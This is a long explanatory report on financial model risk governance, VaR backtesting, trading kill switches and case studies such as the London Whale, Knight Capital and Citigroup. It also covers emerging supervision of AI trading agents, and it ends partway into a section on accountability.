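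The two texts differ on how to keep validation independent. The PRA expects banks that use internal models for their capital requirements to give validators separate reporting lines from developers and model owners. The US agencies put more weight on how rigorous the review is than on who the reviewers report to. They have a point, since a demanding colleague can review a model better than a lenient outsider. But reporting lines are much quicker for a supervisor to check, because judging rigour means redoing part of the review.

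Validators usually make a recommendation, and a separate person or committee approves the model, often for a limited set of uses. When the business need is urgent, the US agencies accept a bank using a model before validation is complete if the bank warns users of the model's limitations and adds controls. The fund could let an unvalidated model propose sales of up to $2 million instead of $20 million.

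### Monitoring, overlays, changes and retirement

After approval, the firm monitors the model against thresholds for acceptable performance. The firm should choose these thresholds during development, because anyone who chooses them later can pick ones the model already meets.

When a model falls short and a repair will take months, the firm may add an overlay, which is a documented, standing adjustment to the model's output. An overlay can also change who decides. Suppose ordinary volatility has risen for good, so the fund's model overstates the chance of turbulence. Until the developer can re-estimate the model, the fund subtracts 10 percentage points from every probability. A forecast of 75%, which would have triggered an automatic sale, becomes 65% and falls within the referral band of 7.5% to 70%, so the portfolio manager decides. A forecast of 15%, which would have gone to the manager,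 becomes 5%, and the fund keeps its shares automatically.

SS1/23 uses the term "post-model adjustment" for both overlays and overrides of single outputs. A firm does better to keep the two separate, because a manager's authority to reject one proposal shouldn't include the power to alter all future ones. The PRA expects every adjustment to have a written justification, criteria for reducing or removing it, and an independent review. Reports should show the results with and without the adjustment. If a firm keeps adjusting for the same weakness, it should consider rebuilding the model.

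Firms usually require fresh approval only for material changes. This works badly for a model that re-estimates itself, because many small changes can add up to a large one. If the calm state's standard deviation rises by 0.01 percentage points a month, no single update looks important. But after 20 months it has risen from 0.8% to 1.0%, the change that cut the example's 70% to 36%. The PRA therefore wants firms to test for material changes that build up over time in such models, by comparing the model's outputs before and after the changes with actual outcomes. The fund could do this by running the approved version alongside the live one.

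A retired model stays in the inventory with the reason for its removal, and may be useful for comparison with its successor. Before switching it off, the owner has to find every program that uses its output. Otherwise a sizing program could keep using the model's last label for weeks.

### A sample table of rights

SS1/23 distinguishes the model's owner, who is accountable for its development, implementation and use, from its developers, users and validators. This table applies those roles to the regime model at a fund large enough to fill them.

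| Right | Who holds it | Check on that person or group |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and request changes | Portfolio manager, as user | Model committee can refuse |
| Build and test the model | Developer | Validator repeats the main tests |
| Rank the model's importance | Head of research, as owner | Validator reassesses the rank |
| Recommend approval, conditions or rejection | Validator | Internal audit reviews the process |
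| Approve the model and its uses | Model committee, chaired by the chief risk officer | Board receives regular reports |
| Accept or override one proposal | Portfolio manager | Shadow portfolio measures the result |
| Set the VaR limit | Risk manager | Board's risk appetite caps it |
| Add or extend an overlay | Owner proposes, committee approves | Overlay expires after three months |
| Change data, code or settings | Developer if minor, committee if material | Log of all changes and a parallel run |
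| Suspend the model | Risk manager, alone and at once | Committee reviews it the next day |
| Restore or retire the model | Model committee | Validator gives a written opinion |

The portfolio manager, who gains most from a lenient model, can't change the model or the limit. The developer can make minor changes alone, so the committee has to define "minor" precisely, for example as a change that would have moved none of the past year's probabilities by more than two percentage points.

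One person can suspend the model, but only a committee can restore it. This rule makes sense when a suspension costs little, but missing a turbulent period costs this fund $4 million. The suspension therefore needs a fallback, such as asking the manager to review the position every evening.

A small fund may have to combine roles. SS1/23 allows a model's owner to also be its developer or user, which leaves the validator as the main independent check. If nobody inside the firm is independent, an outside validator is probably worth the fee.

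### The VaR backtest

Most of the rights in the table depend on somebody's judgement, but banking regulators have a rule that automatically reduces a model's authority when its record is poor. The rule applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses.

Each day the bank compares its loss with the one-day VaR at the 1% level (also called 99% VaR) from the evening before. A day on which the loss is larger is an exception. A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, although luck can produce more or fewer. If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly k of them is

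P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where p is the true daily chance of an exception and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee sorts the results into green, amber and red zones, each with a multiplier for the bank's capital. The last two columns compare a correct model (p = 1%) with one whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should (p = 2%).

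| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if p = 1% | Chance if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

These are the multipliers in the current Basel standard, which dates from January 2023. They apply to a measure based on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, although the backtest still uses VaR. The older standard multiplied VaR by between 3 and 4. The US, the EU and the UK have been slow to adopt the new standard, so a bank may still be using the old multipliers.

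If the bank's average measure is $100 million, a fifth exception raises the main part of its capital requirement from $150 million to $170 million, and nobody has to prove that the model is wrong. Because the rule is so simple, it sometimes misjudges models. A correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, and one with double the proper exception rate stays in the green zone about 44% of the time.

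A longer record would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, the correct model should have about 10 exceptions and the poor one about 20. A rule that penalised models with 15 or more exceptions would penalise the correct model about 8% of the time and miss the poor one about 10% of the time. But the bank would need four years of data, and by then either the model or the market may have changed.

Exceptions also tend to cluster, which the formula does not account for. Suppose the fund's VaR always assumes a daily volatility of 1%, while the true figure is 0.8% in calm markets and 2.4% in turbulent ones. A calm year would have 0.45 exceptions on average, so the VaR would look too cautious, but if 20 turbulent days followed, they would have 3.3 on average.

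Bad luck can also hit many banks at once, and the higher capital requirements that follow can force them all to cut back during a crisis. After the market crash of March 2020, the EU temporarily let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not result from flaws in a bank's model. This was sensible, but it meant supervisors again had to use the judgement that the automatic rule was meant to avoid.

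The Basel standard has a harsher rule for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, can no longer use its model to calculate its capital requirement and must use a standard formula instead. The first test is lenient, since a desk whose losses exceed its 1% VaR on 5% of days would fail it in just under half of all years.

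### The London Whale

Backtesting is useful only if someone acts on the results and the desk can't easily replace the model. JPMorgan replaced the VaR model for one of its portfolios while the desk was in breach of its limit, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. A US Senate subcommittee and a task force at the bank investigated the losses.

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts, partly to protect the bank in a downturn. In early 2012 the office's traders in London added huge positions that partly offset the existing ones, but the portfolio's net size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market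 called him the London Whale.

In mid-January, the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. According to the request, a new VaR model was coming that would lower the figure.

The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without shrinking the portfolio. Because the limit stayed the same, the office could now hold about twice as much as before. Under the old model, it would have had to request an increase in its limit from $95 million to $190 million, which would surely have drawn more questions.

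The person who developed the model had never built a VaR model before and reported to a trader who wanted a new one. Staff ran it by manually copying data from one Excel spreadsheet to another. The reviewers considered this process prone to error but approved the model anyway.

One spreadsheet calculated relative changes incorrectly, dividing the difference between an old and a new rate by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the correct relative change is 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet would have given 0.10 ÷ 2.10, or 4.8%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change and made the market look half as volatile. It may not explain the whole fall in VaR, since the bank expected a lower figure from the new method anyway.

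The reviewers' backtest used only some of the days in a two-month period. A short test can still catch a large error. If returns follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a VaR set at half its proper level on about 12% of days, or about five days in 40. But the test must include all 40 days and use honestly reported profits and losses. The traders had also valued some positions too favourably, and JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

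JPMorgan had better information. In February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but the office's chief market risk officer wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. In May, JPMorgan disclosed a $2 billion loss, returned to the old VaR model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

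The positions, rather than the spreadsheet, caused the loss, and managers who ignored so many other breaches might have ignored the VaR limit too. But replacing the model removed one of the few limits that had come to the chief executive's attention. JPMorgan had a model inventory of sorts, a review group and an approval process. Under the sample table, a trader's subordinate would not have built the model, and a committee would have had to compare the old and new results before the change.

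### SR 26-2 and the texts from Britain and the FSB

JPMorgan's failure came less than a year after American regulators published SR 11-7 in April 2011. That guidance, which SR 26-2 has now replaced, already called for effective challenge. This is a reason to doubt that guidance alone will prevent such losses, though new guidance takes time to change a bank's habits.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced the new text on 17 April, describes the revision as a move towards controls tailored to each bank's models and size. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The JPMorgan model would still count despite its spreadsheets,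 because it rested on statistical theory. Britain's PRA uses a wider definition and also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rules that fall outside it but affect important decisions.

The US guidance is not binding, and the text states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. A bank could therefore go without a model inventory, but supervisors could act if a neglected model endangered the bank. SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

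The third text is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026. Four of its 12 practices cover governance of the whole firm, and eight cover the management of AI from inception to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Materiality matters here too, because the Board wants firms to assess the importance and risks of each use at the start and again later. If a system is hard to explain, a firm should consider a more explainable one or add controls to compensate, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

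| | US guidance, SR 26-2 | British SS1/23 | FSB sound practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | April 2026 | May 2024 | Published October 2026 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and large investment firms that use internal models for capital | Financial institutions of all kinds |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Covered if they meet the definition of a model | Covered, with specific advice on agents |
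| Independence of validators | Enough to stay objective | Separate reporting lines | Less specific |
| Pressure to comply | None from the text itself | Yearly self-assessment and a named senior manager | No legal force |

The third row shows the largest difference. The Prudential Regulation Authority says SS1/23 applies to models "regardless of technology", and its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs. A language model that reads the news and labels the market "turbulent" would probably qualify. It is less clear whether an agent's tools, memory and instructions are part of the same model or need separate entries in the inventory.

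### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Under the American exclusion, SR 26-2 covers a hidden Markov model or a conventional machine-learning classifier that outputs "turbulent, 70%", but not a language model that outputs the same thing. This is odd, because the language model's confidence level is much harder to check.

The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. Its objection is that the regulators removed one framework without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and thresholds for performance. Agents work in networks in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread before anyone knows whose it is. The article asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its important processes.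 (Whether that person is also liable is a separate matter.)

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They direct banks to use existing risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request is a reasonable first step towards rules for a new technology, but it doesn't give banks a way to validate agents.

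Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sees less of a problem. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Examiners seem to be using them. By October, the three agencies were asking banks what limits they placed on agents, how they approved and recorded agents' actions, and how they could shut the agents down, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

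On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. It recommends judging a system by the possible consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is (OCC, 2026). A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, if the fund's simple regime model can sell shares by itself, it needs tighter control than a language model that writes the fund's monthly letter. The framework has four sample risk tiers but no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026).

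The framework fills part of the gap by showing banks what an OCC examiner may look for. But it creates no requirements, the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and it comes from only one of the three agencies. The remaining gap is more in written standards than in supervision. An examiner can still criticise an unsafe agent, but the bank has no agreed standard that defines adequate validation in advance. Large banks can probably manage without one, since they talk to their examiners all year. A smaller bank that buys an agent from a supplier has more reason to want one.

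### Validating agents that keep changing

The banks and insurers at the Bank of England's roundtables also thought traditional validation would not scale to agents, a problem any written standard would have to deal with. One reason is the workload. Suppose a full validation takes one validator 20 working days. The fund's regime model has one material change a year, so it needs 20 days. In the same year, an agent might have six new versions of its language model from the supplier, 12 revisions of its instructions and two new tools. Validating all 20 changes would take 400 days, or nearly two full-time validators for one agent. A bank with 30 such agents would need about 55 validators.

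An AI agent may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may alter it without the bank's involvement. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its framework that validating such a system once may not be enough. The Financial Stability Board also warns that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, PYMNTS reports.

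The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it isn't a reason for firms to validate less. They can negotiate with suppliers for fixed versions, which reduces the number of changes. They can also automate much of the testing by running every new version on the same full set of past cases with known correct answers.

Passing a test without errors proves more when the test has more cases. If a version makes errors on 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent cases without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean run makes an error rate above 1% unlikely. But at a 1% error rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would still make about four errors a day. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The tests also cover only the kinds of situation that the testers thought to include, and an agent's worst errors may come from a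 combination of tools and data that they never tried.

Limits on authority can make up for some of this uncertainty. After each material change, the fund could return its agent to human-in-the-loop control. Once the new version has passed the stored cases and completed, say, 100 orders without breaking a rule, it could regain the right to trade up to $100,000 at a time. If an order later breaks a rule, the agent would automatically lose that right, even if the violation might have been bad luck.

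## Who can stop a trading system, and does stopping work?

Taking away an agent's right to trade after it breaks a rule protects the firm from the agent's next order, but not from the orders it has already sent. Firms, brokers and exchanges have several layers of controls for stopping those, and only some of the layers work without a person.

### From the order check to the market-wide halt

The earliest check happens before an order leaves the firm. Code compares the order with limits on its price and size and on the number of messages the system is sending. A hard block rejects an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it, while a soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. A hard block at $1 million per order would stop a mistaken order for $20 million, but a faulty program could still send 20 orders for $1 million each unless another limit covered the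 total.

Real-time alerts cover the orders that pass these checks. An alert might show that a program is trading ten times as fast as usual, but the program keeps trading until somebody reads the alert, decides that something is wrong and acts.

The usual way to stop a trading system is a kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and blocks new ones. A firm can connect the switch to a loss limit so that it works automatically, but in most cases a person decides to use it. The switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm keeps whatever the system has already bought.

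Exchanges have their own controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have arrangements to manage volatility, suspend a member's access, and cancel orders and trades. Venues commonly pause trading in a share automatically after a sharp price move, but staff usually decide whether to suspend a member. The last control is a halt of the whole market. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 automatically stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes.

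| Control | Works automatically? | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Yes | The limit, and rare exceptions to it |
| Soft block | Only the warning | Whether to send the order anyway |
| Real-time alert | Only the alert | Whether to act |
| Kill switch | Sometimes | When to use it and when to restart |
| Pause in one share | Usually | The size of move that triggers it |
| Suspension of an exchange member | Usually not | Whether to suspend and for how long |
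| Market-wide halt | Yes, in the US | The thresholds, in advance |

### What American and European law requires

In the US, the main duty falls on the broker that connects a trader to an exchange. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a fund can't raise its broker's limit even if its model predicts a profit with high confidence. The rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year but doesn't mention a kill switch.

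European law does. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and a technical standard called RTS 6 gives the details. RTS 6 is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), and Britain kept a copy when it left the EU. It contains these duties:

- The firm must check every order against limits on price, value, volume and number of messages. It may send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.
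- A strategy that has executed a set number of times must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event.
- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, and must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one.
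- It must be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

The European Securities and Markets Authority explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches with written procedures instead of having one button for all its systems, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any group of them. Under RTS 6, the firm chooses who makes that decision, but compliance staff must always have access to the kill switch or be in contact with someone who does.

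Recent changes have left these duties largely alone. In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which requires exchanges to respect better prices displayed elsewhere. The package includes matching changes to Rule 15c3-5, according to *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so its main requirements should survive. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the proposal was still pending in October and that a decision is likely in early 2027. In February 2026, ESMA issued a briefing for national regulators on how to supervise the existing rules. It covers pre-trade controls, including hard and soft blocks, and is summarized in *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (Mondaq, 2026).

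### Knight Capital: nobody knew when to disconnect

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

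In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old Power Peg code, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

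Several controls could have limited the damage. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have exceeded the limit in about a second. The main risk screen showed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

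Technology staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and orders on those servers began to activate Power Peg too. If they had disconnected the router first, their wrong diagnosis would not have added to the losses.

Knight had no automatic control that could halt the router, and its employees had no guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC found that Knight needed such guidance, even though Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention kill switches. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

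Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's procedures without checking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup: a trader could approve a $196 billion mistake

Citigroup's London trading business had many working controls on 2 May 2022, and they blocked or suspended about 94% of a mistaken order by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order by hand, and share prices across Europe fell at the same time. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timeline.

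A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The usual tool for building the list of shares wasn't working, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became one to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

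The trader checked the total, but the check failed too. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead of the index's real price. The field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value.

At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in a window that showed only 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without scrolling down. A final window then showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

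| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold before cancellation | | $1.4bn |

The algorithm sold a relatively small amount because it was spreading the orders over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader noticed a rapidly growing position on a risk screen. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

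Two teams should have noticed the problem sooner. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. Their system showed 284 alerts about large orders, but they telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

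At Citigroup, the right to approve was badly designed, because the trader who proposed the sale could also approve it by removing every soft warning with a single click. The most useful missing limit was a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added this block at $4 billion. The block protects against a disaster but not against every typing error. If a trader typed one extra zero and tried to sell $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be far below the limit and would produce only a warning. Requiring a second person to approve baskets above, say, $200 million would catch such a mistake, but it would also delay some genuine trades.

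### How much a system can lose while people react

The loss from a faulty system is roughly

trading rate × reaction time × cost of undoing each dollar of trades

Reaction time includes noticing the problem, understanding it, finding someone with the authority to act and making the stop work. At Citigroup, three and a half minutes passed from when the trader looked at the risk screen to when the order was cancelled. At that morning's average pace of sales, about $350 million of shares would have been sold in that time.

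Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for every minute of the 45-minute fault. The third column of the table divides the $460 million loss evenly over those minutes. This probably overstates the loss from an early stop, because small positions are cheaper to undo. The last column is based on a common rule of thumb for large trades, that the cost per dollar rises with the square root of the position.

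| Time until the system stops | Unwanted positions | Loss at a constant cost per dollar | Loss if the cost per dollar rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5m | $170,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 seconds | $12m | $850,000 | $37,000 |
| 1 minute | $148m | $10m | $1.5m |
| 10 minutes | $1.5bn | $102m | $48m |
| 45 minutes | $6.65bn | $460m | $460m |

RTS 6 allows an alert to take up to five seconds. Even if a person had acted within a minute of such an alert, Knight could have lost several million dollars. An automatic stop within a second would have kept the loss small.

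A firm can limit how fast a system trades, which reduces the damage a fault does before staff can react. Suppose the fund is selling $20 million of shares over a 6.5-hour day, or about $51,000 a minute. A hard limit of $200,000 a minute leaves room for busy periods. If the program goes wrong and someone takes five minutes to stop it, the unwanted trades come to at most $1 million. At a cost of 0.5% to undo them, the fund loses up to $5,000. If the only person who knows the system is at lunch and the fault lasts 30 minutes, the loss is at most $30,000. Without the limit, a program that traded $20 million a minute could lose $500,000 in five minutes.

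A fund can also use this arithmetic to choose the limit. It decides how much it is willing to lose to a fault, measures in a drill how long its staff take to stop the system, and calculates from these the fastest trading it can allow. The drill should happen at an inconvenient time, such as a public holiday, because the Citigroup error occurred on one.

### What it costs to stop

Stopping a trading system can leave a trade half finished, which is one reason firms don't set their controls to stop at the slightest doubt. Suppose a fund is buying $10 million of bank shares and selling $10 million of share-index futures, so that a general fall in the market won't hurt it much. If someone uses the kill switch when the fund has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures, $6 million of the shares are left unhedged. On a day when prices typically move by 4%, the fund could gain or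 lose about $240,000 on those unhedged shares.

The PRA describes a version of this problem at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, but didn't see until after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked on each order, but no screen showed staff that the two orders were linked.

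Stopping can also hurt other traders, because when a market maker cancels its orders, they have fewer people to trade with and prices may move more. This is why ESMA recommends gradual procedures alongside the kill switch and why RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order. Knight's faulty router accounted for roughly 1% of US share trading and the whole firm for about 10%, so disconnecting only the router would have removed far less liquidity than disconnecting the whole firm. A firm can also block orders that would enlarge a position while allowing those that reduce it.

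False alarms also cost money. Suppose a serious fault occurs on two days in 1,000, and an automatic stop catches 95% of faults but also halts trading on 2% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, it would catch about 1.9 faults and make about 20 false stops, so only about one stop in 12 would be justified. If each fault would cost the fund $1 million and each false stop costs $20,000, the automatic stop saves $1.9 million and costs $0.4 million, so it is worth having. If each false stop costs $100,000 because it interrupts hedges, the 20 false stops cost $2 million, and the fund would be slightly better off without the automatic stop.

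After ten unnecessary stops in a row, people with alert fatigue may restart the system without looking, or loosen the control. At Citigroup, one control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than 5% from the time of the order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made such moves common, staff raised the threshold to 15%. That was a reasonable response to false alarms, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. An expiry date on the change would have forced someone to reconsider it.

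### When every firm behaves sensibly

All these controls check for abnormal activity, such as an oversized order, a duplicate or a sudden burst of trading. They may not detect a problem when many firms sell at the same time for the same reason.

Suppose 50 funds each own $40 million of shares and sell half whenever their model gives a high enough probability of turbulence. Each model gives a false alarm on 2% of days. If the funds use unrelated models, an average of one fund a day sells by mistake, and five or more do so on only about 0.3% of days. If all 50 use the same model with the same data, they all sell by mistake on the same days, about five a year, and $1 billion of shares reach the market together each time.

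A validator at any one of these funds would measure a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. Each $20 million sale is within the fund's limits, and no program is malfunctioning. The fund has no reason to use its kill switch, and may even see the falling price as evidence that its model was right.

Trading models can behave alike without being identical, for example because they were trained on the same history or are different agents built on the same language model. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a stock exchange with language models as the traders and found that they consistently followed the strategies they were given. This suggests that agents sharing a model could trade differently if their instructions differ, and that firms which write similar instructions could get similar trades.

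An exchange can help by halting trading, which gives people time to look for the cause and buyers time to arrive. But a halt doesn't change the models' output. If a fall in prices has raised the probability of turbulence above the threshold, the funds will still want to sell when the market reopens. Traders who expect a halt may also sell early to avoid being caught in it. And a fund that can't trade may still have to find cash for its margin payments.

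### Market-wide guardrails and Project Logos

The Bank of England has begun to consider controls for this kind of joint behaviour. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into trading agents' objectives. These were questions for research, and the Bank had not proposed a rule, a threshold or anyone to operate the switch.

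A market-wide switch that stops only AI trading would be harder to design than an ordinary halt, which needs only a price index. The authority would need to know within minutes which orders, across hundreds of firms, came from AI systems. RTS 6 already requires each firm to be able to trace its orders to an algorithm, but that information would have to reach the authority in time. The switch's effect would also depend on whether AI systems were mainly buying or selling. Suppose they account for $900 million of sell orders and $300 million of buy orders, while people want to sell $100 million and buy $200 million. Stopping the AI systems would leave more buy orders than sell orders. But if the AI systems were mainly market makers buying from frightened people, stopping them would make the fall worse.

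Changing the agents' objectives would avoid the need to identify a crisis in real time, but a fund that tells its agent to sell more slowly for the sake of the market may get a worse price than competitors that don't. Firms would therefore have little reason to make the change alone, and a regulator would need a way to check that they had made it.

The Bank is studying these questions through simulations. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She wrote that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to learn when AI agents might herd (trade in the same direction at the same time) and so make a crisis worse.

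The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced the resulting project on 4 June 2026. The BIS is working with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, according to its *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers will have language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test the agents under stress and explore ways of changing their behaviour.

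The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not published results, so it provides no evidence yet that language-model agents herd more than rule-based managers do. It is well suited to testing whether a shared model leads to shared decisions, because the researchers can change the model, the instructions or the data separately. It may be less informative about a collapse that takes minutes, because the agents act as portfolio managers and the speed of such a collapse also depends on market makers, execution algorithms and how quickly people can stop them.

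## Who answers when a model-based decision goes wrong?

After a firm stops a faulty trading system, it still has to settle who is responsible for the losses. The FCA's Mills Review notes that an AI system can't be responsible, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute it. Firms and people can be held responsible in four ways, each with its own test.

| Kind of answering | Who demands it | What they usually have to show | Possible result |
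|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's liability to regulators | Regulator | The firm broke a rule, even if nobody lost money | Fine, restrictions |
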